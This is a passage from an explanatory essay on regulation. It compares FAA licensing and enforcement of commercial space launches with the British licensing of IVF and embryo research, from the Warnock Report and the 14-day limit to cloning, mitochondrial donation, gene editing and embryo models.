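The licence holder must send the FAA details of each mission at least 60 days ahead, unless the FAA already has them or agrees to different timing. Officials may watch any licensed work by the company or its contractors. During the countdown, the company normally gives them a console showing the countdown's progress, access to every communications channel and a way to speak to the mission director. Few regulators can follow a dangerous activity this closely as it happens.

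If an accident kills or seriously injures someone, the company must notify the FAA immediately. For other mishaps it has 24 hours. The company must submit a written report within five days, then find the root causes and tell the FAA what it has learned. It cannot fly again until it has taken steps to prevent a repeat, unless the FAA agrees otherwise.

The company leads the investigation of its own accident. This makes some sense, because its engineers know the rocket and have the flight data, but they also have a strong incentive to finish quickly. In July 2024 the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 failed in orbit. The FAA agreed that public safety was not at risk and let Falcon 9 flights resume about two weeks later, while the investigation continued.

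Part 450 also allows for tests that may end in an explosion. If a company and the FAA agree beforehand on what might break, that damage does not count as a mishap. This exception applies only if nobody is seriously hurt, no outside property is damaged, and no hazardous debris leaves the planned area. A company can therefore learn from failed prototypes without a formal investigation each time.

### What happens when companies break the rules

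SpaceX tested the FAA's authority in December 2020 with SN8, a Starship prototype. The FAA was concerned that, in the weather at the time, the blast from an explosion might carry far enough to put the public at more risk than the rules allowed. SpaceX asked for a waiver, the FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The prototype crashed on landing, but nobody was hurt.

The FAA ordered SpaceX to investigate its safety culture and decision-making, and stopped tests at the site that might endanger the public, but did not fine the company. The next prototype, SN9, flew less than eight weeks after SN8. The FAA later required one of its inspectors to be at the site for Starship flights, and in March 2021 SpaceX had to postpone a launch because the inspector had not arrived. Such delays may matter more than a fine to a company trying to test quickly, but the SN8 case shows that a licence holder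 can ignore a refusal and fly again within two months.

In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023. It alleged that SpaceX had used an unapproved control room and skipped a required readiness check for a Falcon 9 launch in June, and proposed a fine of $175,000 for each. It also alleged that the company had used an unapproved fuel facility for a July launch of its larger Falcon Heavy rocket, and proposed a fine of $283,009, the maximum for one violation at the time. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, accused the FAA of overreach and threatened to sue. SpaceX was then advertising a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million, so the proposed fines totalled less than 1% of the price of one flight.

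In December 2017 the FCC refused permission for four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they were so small that tracking systems might lose them. Swarm had them launched from India the following month anyway. The FAA did not license that rocket and could not have stopped the launch.

In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight, including a duty to report to the FCC before future launches. The payment was larger than the one proposed for SpaceX, and Swarm had far less money. The FCC had failed to prevent the launch, but it still had leverage because Swarm needed its permission to transmit from every satellite it hoped to operate. In 2019 the FCC licensed a network of 150 Swarm satellites.

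### Passengers and new activities in orbit

The FAA protects people under the flight path much more than people inside the rocket. In 2004 Congress barred it from setting safety rules for passengers and crew unless a design or operating practice had already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Lawmakers wanted companies to gain experience before officials settled on a standard. The ban was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently until January 2028.

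In the meantime, a company must warn passengers of the risks in writing and tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers who still want to fly sign a consent form. This may be reasonable for wealthy adventurers, who know they are taking an unusual risk. It is harder to defend as ticket sales grow, because passengers have little means of judging a rocket's design. The small number of people who have flown on these vehicles is a good argument against writing detailed rules, but Congress has now relied on it for over twenty years.

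Congress has legislated for commercial space one activity at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space* describes separate laws for launch and re-entry, radio, and imaging of the Earth. As a result, no agency has clear authority to supervise a company that repairs satellites, runs a private space station or mines an asteroid, although Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty calls for continuing supervision of private activities.

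Officials have sometimes used the payload review to fill the gap. In 2016 they asked Moon Express, a lunar-mining company, to volunteer information about how it would comply with the treaty, and then approved its plan to land on the Moon. But the FAA can consider a mission only before launch. If Moon Express had reached the Moon and changed its plans, the FAA would have had no continuing licence to suspend.

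People in the industry call the missing permission "mission authorization". *Clearing the Path to Mission Authorization* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, sets out a framework for it. Companies have a reason to want a framework, since investors and insurers dislike uncertainty about whether a mission will be allowed to fly. Companies disagree with one another, and with members of Congress, about how much power the responsible agency should have.

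### The push for lighter rules

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry", to speed up approvals and greatly increase the number of launches by 2030. It directed the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450 and environmental reviews, and the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise new activities in orbit. The following March an official advisory group, the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), recommended limiting environmental review and re-examining the risk criteria, among other changes.

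On 30 July 2026, the FAA went further and proposed waiving requirements under 13 statutes, most of them environmental laws, for launch and re-entry licences and launch sites (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026, *Cleared for Launch*). It relies on a power to waive a legal requirement that is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. Because that list omits the environment, a rule that protects only sea turtles, for instance, is easy to waive on this reading, even if it works well.

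Companies had until 31 August to comment, and Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* (2026) advised them to build a record that would help the rule survive a court challenge. The FAA will probably have to defend using the power to set aside parts of 13 laws for a whole industry at once.

The FAA justifies the change by pointing to "needless delays", according to the aviation magazine FLYING. The Heritage Foundation used the same phrase in 1984. FLYING also reports a forecast of over 4,000 launches and re-entries in the next decade. SpaceX gave a recent example of delay in September 2024. It said that Starship had been ready for its fifth flight since early August but that the FAA did not expect to approve it until late November. The FAA replied that SpaceX had triggered further review by changing its plans. It approved the flight in October.

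Supporters of lighter rules can also cite the safety record. The FAA says that the more than 1,170 launches and re-entries it has licensed or permitted have not killed or injured any member of the public. That record does not cover crew, and one of the pilots died when a Virgin Galactic test flight crashed in October 2014. Dempsey's *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* (2016) cites the crash, and the explosion of an Antares rocket that month, as a reason to pay more attention to safety.

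The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all 1,170 operations had been exactly at the current limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected total would have been about 0.12 casualties. Even at ten times that risk, there would have been roughly a 30% chance of no casualties. The record is therefore compatible both with rules that are too strict and with launches that are more dangerous than the FAA believes. It also counts only injured people, so it can't be used to judge whether the environmental reviews are worthwhile.

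Environmental groups oppose the waivers and point to damage from past launches. FLYING reports that aviation safety advocates are also worried about falling debris and disruption to air travel. In January 2025, for example, a Starship broke up over the Caribbean, and airline pilots had to divert or wait while debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA later confirmed a report of minor damage to a car there. Nobody was hurt, but four thousand more operations would create many more opportunities for such accidents.

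The two complaints need different remedies. The FAA could reduce delays by hiring more reviewers or by agreeing on methods earlier, without lowering any standard. Waiving an environmental requirement saves time because the FAA no longer has to check for the harm that the requirement covers. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) observes that both agencies are moving towards reviewing only the interests that Congress expressly assigned to them. This makes each agency's job clearer, but harms that Congress assigned to no agency may go unexamined.

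To limit orbital debris, Part 450 already makes companies empty the fuel tanks and batteries of stages left in orbit, so that the stages do not explode. The FAA had also proposed making companies remove these stages within 25 years. In January 2026 it stopped work on that rule, saying it would consider the comments it had received and review its legal authority, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule* (2026).

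The European Commission, by contrast, has proposed an EU Space Act, published in June 2025, that would replace 13 national laws with common rules on debris, collisions and cyber security, starting in 2030. The rules would also apply to foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. Supporters say that one set of rules would be simpler than 13, while the US government and American companies have objected to the cost and to Europe regulating American companies. If the European Parliament and the member states adopt the act in this form, an American satellite operator could avoid a debris rule at home but still have to meet the EU's to keep its European customers.

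## IVF in Britain: from a voluntary scheme to a licence backed by criminal law

IVF came from a small team that the British state had refused to fund, whereas governments paid for the first space rockets. Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, was trying to fertilise human eggs in the laboratory. Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, could collect them by keyhole surgery. They fertilised human eggs in 1969 and were soon growing embryos for several days. In February 1971 they asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), then the main British funder of medical research, for long-term support.

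*Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), a study of the council's archives, gives several reasons for the refusal. Referees feared that babies would be born with fatal abnormalities and wanted experiments on primates first. They doubted that the proposed clinic could look after its patients properly, and they thought population control mattered more than treating infertility. They were also annoyed by the pair's frequent appearances in the press. Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo, according to the historians' summary of the study for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity.

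The MRC had earlier offered both men posts at its new research centre in London, with laboratories and 20 hospital beds, but Edwards preferred to stay in Cambridge. If they had accepted, IVF might have developed under the direct control of a public body.

Instead they carried on with private money. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, had already endowed Edwards's post at Cambridge, according to the biographical article *Robert Edwards*. He and his colleague Jean Purdy spent years travelling between Cambridge and Steptoe's hospital in Oldham, where Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first IVF baby, on 25 July 1978. By the time the team's work had produced two healthy babies, as many as 282 women had had 457 cycles of treatment. The MRC then dropped its opposition and became an enthusiastic funder. It had withheld its own money for eight years, but it had no power to forbid the work.

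### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies on IVF and embryo research. Six of its sixteen members were doctors. The others included a judge, a solicitor, a theologian, two social workers and Anne McLaren, who ran an MRC laboratory that studied mammalian embryos. The committee took evidence from many organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public.

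The committee published the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, two years later. Its members did not think adding up benefits and harms could settle the matter, because some people would find a procedure unacceptable however useful it was. They concluded from the evidence that most people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", even if those people disagreed about where to put them.

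The committee also declined to say when life or personhood begins. It thought these questions seemed factual but that any answer would include a moral judgement, so it asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. British law at the time gave some protection to an embryo in the womb, mainly through the rules on abortion, but did not give it a right to life. No law had been written specifically for embryos outside the body.

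The members agreed that a human embryo should have a "special status", below that of a child but above that of other laboratory material, so nobody should experiment on human embryos if animals or some other method would do. Most members still wanted to allow research, because they believed that IVF could not have been developed without it and would not improve without more. They recommended making it a crime to use an embryo without a licence.

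### Why 14 days

The committee needed a time limit on research but admitted that it could not derive one from biology, because each stage of an embryo's development leads into the next and none is more important than the others. It still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly as it travels to the womb, and starts to attach itself there on about the sixth day. This process, implantation, is complete between the eleventh and thirteenth days. On the fourteenth or fifteenth day a ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears, which is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Sometimes two streaks form, and the embryo becomes identical twins. Twinning cannot happen after this point, so the committee treated the streak as the beginning of an individual's development.

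Its witnesses had proposed limits on either side of this date. Some groups wanted to stop research when implantation begins, while the MRC and the Royal College of Physicians suggested stopping when it ends. The British Medical Association favoured 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop. People who cared only about whether the embryo could feel pain would have accepted a limit a few days before day 22, when the neural tube begins to close.

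The committee chose 14 days, just before the streak usually appears. This date was attractive partly because it also came soon after implantation and well before any possibility of pain, so people could accept it for different reasons without agreeing on what makes an embryo valuable.

### The dissents

Three groups of members dissented. Two members wanted to let licensed, non-profit agencies arrange surrogate pregnancies. The other two groups objected to the recommendations on embryos.

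John Marshall, a neurologist, and the social workers Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker opposed all experiments on embryos. They argued that it was wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also denied that a ban would stop progress, and pointed to heart transplants. The first patients died, but surgeons had operated on each one hoping to save them. They thought doctors could improve IVF in the same way, by trying to produce a baby each time.

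Four other members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The majority replied that leftover embryos tend to be poor specimens, because doctors transfer the best ones to the patient. They added that scientists could not study fertilisation, or find out whether frozen eggs were safe to use, without sometimes creating an embryo. The two groups of opponents made up seven of the sixteen members, so the majority for allowing the creation of embryos for research was narrow.

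There was much less disagreement about the need for a licensing authority. The committee called creating one "by far the most urgent" of its 64 recommendations. It wanted the authority to have a lay chair, because the public might not trust a body that doctors and scientists controlled.

### Powell's bill and the voluntary scheme

Parliament was at first hostile to embryo research. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) found that most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the debates of autumn 1984 were firmly against it. That December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 MPs backed the bill by 238 votes to 66 at its second reading, the first full debate on a bill. But the government did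 not support it, and its opponents used up the limited time available for such bills, so it failed.

The MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists meanwhile set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. According to an MRC memo from November 1984, officials were already discussing the idea, and the health secretary was believed to want urgent self-regulation because he was worried about pressure for a moratorium. The authority issued guidelines based on the Warnock Report, including the 14-day limit. It visited clinics and laboratories and approved those that complied.

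The authority's licences had no legal force, since the work was lawful without its approval. It could not demand entry to a laboratory, fine anyone or close a clinic. A scientist who kept an embryo for 20 days might have lost colleagues' respect, and perhaps a grant, but would not have broken the law. The scheme also left researchers exposed. Its approval would not have protected them if Parliament had passed a bill like Powell's, and two professional bodies could hardly convince opponents that they judged their own members' work independently.

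### How the vote changed

Between 1985 and 1990 scientists campaigning for embryo research stressed inherited disease more than infertility. They hoped to test embryos before placing them in the womb, so that parents at risk of passing on a serious disorder could avoid a late abortion. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers said it might help eliminate genetic diseases. By January 1988 a briefing for MPs from the campaign group Progress gave five lines to IVF treatment and 28 to "preventing handicap".

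Powell made this easier for them. He approved of testing embryos as long as doctors meant to transfer the healthy ones, which cost him the support of some anti-abortion campaigners. He also challenged the scientists to name the projects his bill would stop. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure helped start serious work on embryo testing in 1986, although animal researchers had shown in 1968 that it was possible. Johnson had been one of the campaigners, so he was not neutral, but the article draws on archives from both sides, including Powell's papers.

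In its own bill, the government offered Parliament two versions of the main clause, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. The parties let their members vote according to conscience. The House of Lords chose licensing by 234 votes to 80 in February 1990, and the Commons did the same in April by 364 to 193.

Five days before the Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancy after embryo testing. Winston said this decisively altered opinion in Parliament. The announcement may have changed some votes, but the Lords had already supported research by almost three to one, and the five-year campaign was probably more important.

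### What the 1990 Act banned and what it licensed

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November 1990, and its licensing rules took effect the following August. It banned some activities outright and allowed others only under a licence. The table gives examples from the Act as originally passed.

| Rule | Examples | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Banned, even for licence holders | Keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears; placing a human embryo in an animal; placing an animal embryo in a woman | 10 years |
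| Lawful only with a licence | Creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body; storing eggs or sperm; treating a patient with donated eggs or sperm | 2 years |

The division limits what officials can decide. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which the Act created to run the system, can judge whether a laboratory is competent or a project worthwhile, but only Parliament can allow a project to run to day 15, however valuable the results might be. The Warnock Committee had wanted Parliament to settle the most disputed questions rather than leave them to the authority's discretion.

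Membership of the HFEA also followed the committee's advice. The chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher. People with those backgrounds had to make up at least a third but less than half of the other members, so the authority had expert knowledge without an expert majority.

The Act left some fertility treatment unlicensed. In one technique, called GIFT, a doctor placed eggs and sperm in the woman's fallopian tube so that fertilisation happened inside her body. A clinic that used a couple's own fresh eggs and sperm did not need a licence for GIFT, because Parliament had designed the licence around embryos and GIFT did not create one in the laboratory. Patients could still face some of the same risks as in IVF, including multiple pregnancies.

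### Getting and keeping a licence

The 1990 Act provided for three kinds of licence, for treatment, storage and research. Treatment and storage licences could last up to five years. A research licence covered a single project for up to three years, so a laboratory needed another licence to start a different project.

A research project had to serve one of five purposes:

- improving infertility treatment
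- understanding the causes of congenital disease
- understanding the causes of miscarriage
- developing contraception
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation

Ministers could add to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The HFEA also had to be satisfied that the project needed human embryos, which was how the "special status" affected an ordinary application.

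Every licence names one individual as the "person responsible", who supervises the work and must make sure that the staff are suitable, the equipment and procedures are adequate, and everyone follows the licence's conditions. A hospital therefore cannot answer a complaint by saying that several departments shared the job. The HFEA can revoke the licence if the person responsible fails to carry out these duties.

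The conditions include written consent from the people whose eggs or sperm created the embryo, and records in a form the HFEA sets. Inspectors may enter licensed premises at any reasonable time, examine the equipment and records, and watch the work. The original Act called for a yearly inspection, although the HFEA could skip one it considered unnecessary. If officials suspected a crime, they could ask a magistrate for a search warrant.

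When the HFEA suspected that it had grounds to revoke a licence, it could suspend the licence at once for up to three months. Suspension was probably a more immediate threat to a fertility clinic than prison, because the clinic would have to stop treating patients and would lose the income. The licence holder could appeal, first within the HFEA and then to the courts on a point of law. In England and Wales, nobody could start a prosecution without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which kept opponents of embryo research from bringing private cases against scientists.

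The HFEA also publishes a code of practice, which it can revise much more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. This lets it update the everyday rules while the outright bans stay fixed. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime, but the HFEA takes breaches into account when deciding whether a clinic should keep its licence.

### A limit that an inspector can check

If Parliament had told scientists to stop "before the embryo becomes an individual", inspectors would have had to settle a philosophical argument in every laboratory. A rule based on the primitive streak alone would have required someone to examine each embryo at the right moment and recognise the streak.

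Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared. In its original wording, it treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of 14 days "beginning with the day when the gametes are mixed" (gametes are eggs and sperm), not counting time in frozen storage. A scientist must therefore stop when the streak appears or when the 14 days end, whichever comes first.

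If a laboratory mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March, that counts as day 1 and the 14-day period ends on 14 March. If staff freeze the embryo for three full days during that time, the period ends on 17 March. An inspector can check this by comparing the date of mixing, any dates of freezing and thawing, and the date on which staff destroyed or preserved the embryo. The limit on casualties from a rocket launch, by contrast, depends on engineers' estimates of how the rocket might fail.

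Checking the dates still depends on honest records. An inspector who visits once a year cannot see how long every embryo has been in the incubator, and a scientist could record a false date. But several people usually work in a laboratory, and one of them could notice. Publishing a result from an embryo older than 14 days would also reveal the breach, so scientists who want credit for their work have a strong reason to comply.

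### The American alternative

The United States controlled public funding for IVF research rather than the research itself. In 1979, five years before the Warnock Report, an advisory board to the US health department also suggested a 14-day limit. Federal rules required such a board to review any IVF research before the government funded it. The board lapsed in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so the government funded no IVF research for more than a decade.

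Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. In 1996 it passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a condition on the health department's annual budget, which Congress has kept renewing. The amendment bars the department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a very low risk.

The amendment does not apply to private money. Some states have their own bans, but elsewhere a company can create an embryo, experiment on it and destroy it without a federal licence or time limit. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. The biotechnology company Geron helped pay for the work, which he kept in a separate laboratory from his federally funded research. In 2001 a private fertility institute in Virginia announced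 that it had created embryos specifically to obtain stem cells.

US fertility clinics face lighter federal control than British ones. A 1992 law requires them to report their success rates, but if a clinic refuses, the main consequence is that the government publishes its name. Patients may find the figures useful, but officials cannot use this law to close a bad clinic.

The American arrangement spares taxpayers who object to embryo research from paying for it. It does much less to protect embryos, since privately funded research can continue. British law covers every laboratory regardless of who funds it, but it also gives some embryo research the state's explicit approval.

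### Did the law help British science?

Supporters of the British system say clear rules gave scientists security. Warnock wrote that researchers wanted a law so that they could "get on with their work" (quoted in *'No nameless horrors'*, a prize-winning student essay by Fleischer, 2024). Horsey (2017), in *Warnock Report (1984)*, credits the Warnock committee's permissive approach with enabling scientific and medical advances. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) calls the combination of licences, criminal penalties and a regularly updated code "remarkably resilient", and notes that Britain has since used it in other areas of medicine.

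Clear legislation was evidently not necessary for major discoveries. British teams achieved the first IVF birth and the first pregnancy after embryo testing before the Act existed, and an American achieved the stem-cell breakthrough without a comparable law. But the Act may have helped by protecting research from a ban. British researchers had good reason to fear one after the 1985 vote, and Germany passed a law against embryo research within weeks of the British Act. Compared with a ban, licensing allowed a great deal of work to continue.

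Fleischer also argues that regulation built public trust, citing a 2023 public dialogue that found high confidence in the British rules. This is reasonable evidence that people who learn about the system tend to trust it, but weaker evidence that the law created that trust, because by then IVF had also become familiar and had produced many healthy children.

People who regard an embryo as a human being have a more basic objection. For them, a licence to destroy embryos is wrong however carefully officials supervise it, and a well-run system may make matters worse by making destruction look respectable. A briefing from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, treats the embryo's humanity as something that should not be controversial. It is also hard to say what an embryo in a research laboratory gains from its "special status", since the law requires that it eventually be destroyed.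 The best answer is that the status restricts which projects may use embryos and for how long. This protects embryos against careless use, but it will not satisfy someone who believes they have a right to life.

Others object that the limit is arbitrary. The committee largely conceded this when it said that no single stage of development was decisive. But many useful laws, including the voting age, draw a line through a gradual change, so arbitrariness alone does not discredit the rule. It is harder to justify 14 days over 10 or 20. Twinning is a rather weak reason, because an embryo that can still become two people is not obviously worth less than one that can become only one. A better reason is that the limit leaves a margin before the embryo could possibly feel pain, but a somewhat later limit would do so too.

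The three members who opposed all research predicted in 1984 that any limit would be relaxed, and noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days. Parliament has so far kept the limit, although some now propose extending it to 28 days. But for the limit's first 25 years, scientists could not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days, so the rule hardly restricted their research.

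## Embryo research: how the British licence has coped with new science

When Parliament passed the 1990 Act, the only practical way to make a human embryo was to fertilise an egg. Scientists have since developed other ways. Parliament has to pass another Act to change the wording of the 1990 Act. Ministers can change some rules by regulations, which need a vote in each House but take up much less of Parliament's time. The HFEA can revise its code of practice and adjust licence conditions itself. The time a new technique had to wait has depended largely on which of these changes it needed.

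### Cloning and the meaning of "embryo"

In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's genes, from an unfertilised egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell. In this technique, called cell nuclear replacement, the egg is never fertilised.

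The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Its drafters had thought about cloning and banned replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep had replaced the nucleus of an egg, so the ban did not cover their method.

The government believed that the HFEA could nevertheless license research on cloned human embryos. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group that opposed embryo research, argued in court that an organism made without fertilisation was not an embryo under the Act. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. Under this ruling, a scientist could clone a human embryo without a licence, keep it beyond 14 days and place it in a woman's womb without breaking the Act. This put the government under great pressure to legislate.

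Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks, and it became law on 4 December. The Act made placing in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation a crime, with up to ten years in prison. It did not cover laboratory research, so cloning embryos for research remained outside the licensing system until the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in January 2002.

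The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously upheld the reversal in March 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make an embryo. He gave the example of an old law about dogs, which a court could not stretch to cover cats but could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog.

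The HFEA issued its first licence for cloning research in August 2004, to a team in Newcastle. Parliament did not correct the definition of an embryo until 2008, when it added eggs undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". It also replaced the emergency statute with a general rule about which embryos a clinic may place in a woman.

The courts had filled the gap well before Parliament did, but this was partly luck. A cloned embryo is so similar to a fertilised one that the judges could plausibly say Parliament would have wanted to treat them alike. They would have found it much harder to say this about something that resembled an embryo in only some respects.

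### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease of the brain, heart and muscles, and some affected children die very young. A woman with faulty mitochondria can avoid passing them on by using a donor's egg, but the child will not be genetically related to her.

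Doctors in Newcastle developed a way round this. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. Before the parents' genes combine, they remove the two packets of genes from the donor's egg and replace them with the two from the mother's. The child inherits nearly all of its genes from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. The change can also reach later generations, because a girl born this way may pass on the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

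In 2008 Parliament banned clinics from using embryos with altered genes, but it let ministers make an exception by regulation for serious mitochondrial disease. Nobody was ready to offer the treatment yet. Over the next few years the HFEA organised several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and ministers then drafted the regulations. MPs approved them in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords then approved them by 280 to 48. The regulations came into force that October.

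Even after these votes, a clinic needs specific permission in its licence to offer the treatment, and an HFEA committee must approve each patient. The committee must first decide that her eggs may carry the fault and that a child who inherited it would be at significant risk of serious disease. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017 and approved the first two patients in early 2018. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients.

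That month the Newcastle team reported its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 22 women who had begun the treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and another was still pregnant. All the babies were healthy at birth. In six of them the level of faulty mitochondrial genes was at least 95% lower than in the mother's fertilised egg, and in the other two it was 77% to 88% lower. The doctors thought these levels too low to cause disease.

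Eight young children are too few to show that the technique is safe in the long term. Some faulty mitochondria were transferred with the parents' genes, and their share could grow as a child develops, so the team is still monitoring the children. Case-by-case approval makes this monitoring much easier, because officials and doctors know who has had the treatment and why.

The process took 17 years, from the 2008 Act to the Newcastle report. Much of that time went on research and safety reviews, and a fertility technique that alters inherited genes should probably be introduced slowly. But Parliament's work in 2015 took only a few weeks, because in 2008 it had chosen the one purpose for which ministers could relax the ban.

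### Editing genes under a research licence

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point. She wanted to switch off particular genes to find out which ones an embryo needs in its first seven days. The findings might help explain why some pregnancies fail.

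A licensing committee approved the work in January 2016, and the HFEA announced the decision on 1 February. Niakan already had a research licence, so the committee renewed it with editing included. It added a condition that no editing could begin until a separate research ethics committee had approved the work. She could use only embryos that patients had donated after treatment, and could not place an edited embryo in a woman. The following year her team reported that embryos did not develop properly after losing a gene called OCT4.

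Britain was able to approve the project within months because the committee could apply the same tests it used for any other research licence. Parliament had also happened to remove a legal obstacle several years before anyone used CRISPR on a human embryo. The original Act did not let a research licence authorise changes to an embryo's genes unless ministers made regulations for it, but the 2008 Act dropped this restriction.

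The rules for treatment are much stricter. No clinic may use an embryo with edited nuclear genes to start a pregnancy, and neither ministers nor the HFEA can make an exception. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, later concluded that such editing could be acceptable in some circumstances, but it did not ask for an immediate change to the law, as Williams reported in *Bioethics Council*. The HFEA has not asked for one either. *Modernising fertility law* (2023), its main set of reform proposals, pointed to unresolved questions about safety and effectiveness, and to the ethics of altering future generations.

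### Embryo models

Under the right conditions, human embryonic stem cells, or adult cells reprogrammed to behave like them, can organise themselves into what looks like an early embryo. Scientists call this a stem-cell-based embryo model. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described one that had reached roughly the stage of a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. Such models could help scientists study miscarriage, or test whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, without using a human embryo.

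A model of this kind is made without an egg. The wording that Parliament added in 2008 covers new things that scientists might do to an egg, so it does not obviously apply. The rest of the definition is little help because it says only that an embryo means "a live human embryo". The HFEA regards the models as outside the Act, so a laboratory can make them without a licence.

But the 2003 ruling makes this less certain. A court might decide that a sufficiently complete model is a live human embryo, as the Lords decided that a cloned embryo was. Scientists who had grown the model without a licence could then have committed a crime. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that legal action could effectively halt the field in Britain, and says that a similar interpretation of the law has already done so in Australia.

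Treating the models as embryos would also make the 14-day limit hard to apply, because counting days would not work. The Israeli model needed only eight days to reach the stage at which research on an embryo must stop, and other models skip some stages. An inspector would have to examine the structure and decide how far it had developed.

For now British scientists have a voluntary code, published in 2024 by the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge. Like the Voluntary Licensing Authority of the 1980s, it has no legal force. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but wants Parliament to state that embryo models are legally distinct from embryos and to ban anyone from placing one in a woman or an animal for reproduction. It also wants a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of new rules. This approach seems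 sensible while the models remain incomplete. If one could ever develop into a baby, it would be hard to defend treating it differently from an embryo because of how it began.

By contrast, the Act bars clinics from using eggs or sperm grown from stem cells in treatment, even if they proved safe, because it requires any eggs or sperm used in treatment to come from a person's ovaries or testes.

### Should the limit move to 28 days?

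The 14-day limit began to matter in 2016, when two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Scientists now destroy some embryos because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council.

In 2023 the HFEA asked only for a way to reconsider the limit without reopening the whole Act. A year later it recommended that scientists be able to apply, one project at a time, to keep embryos for up to 28 days. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak (BioNews, 2024). Otherwise scientists would still have to stop when the streak appeared, at about 14 days.

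Supporters' main arguments are medical. The body's basic plan and the beginnings of several organs appear in the third and fourth weeks, and doctors know relatively little about what goes wrong then. Thompson called this period a "black box" and said that research might identify early problems in pregnancy or explain how congenital diseases begin. From about 28 days, scientists can study tissue that women have donated after ending a pregnancy, so extending the limit beyond that point would be less useful. Supporters also say that patients who donate embryos want researchers to learn as much as possible from them.

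These benefits are plausible but uncertain. Nobody has shown that a human embryo would develop normally in a dish for four weeks, without the support of a womb. If it did not, researchers might learn more about the effects of growing embryos in a dish than about pregnancy. Embryo models and animal embryos may answer some of the same questions, although scientists would still need real human embryos to check whether the models are accurate.

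People who believe that an embryo has a right to life think the proposal would only prolong something already wrong. Others accept research up to 14 days but think that an embryo deserves more protection as it develops. A 28-day embryo has a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord. In the Warnock Committee's time, even people concerned only with pain favoured a limit before 28 days. An embryo almost certainly cannot feel pain at 28 days, since the necessary nerve connections form much later, but the new limit would reduce the safety margin that made 14 days acceptable to people with different views.

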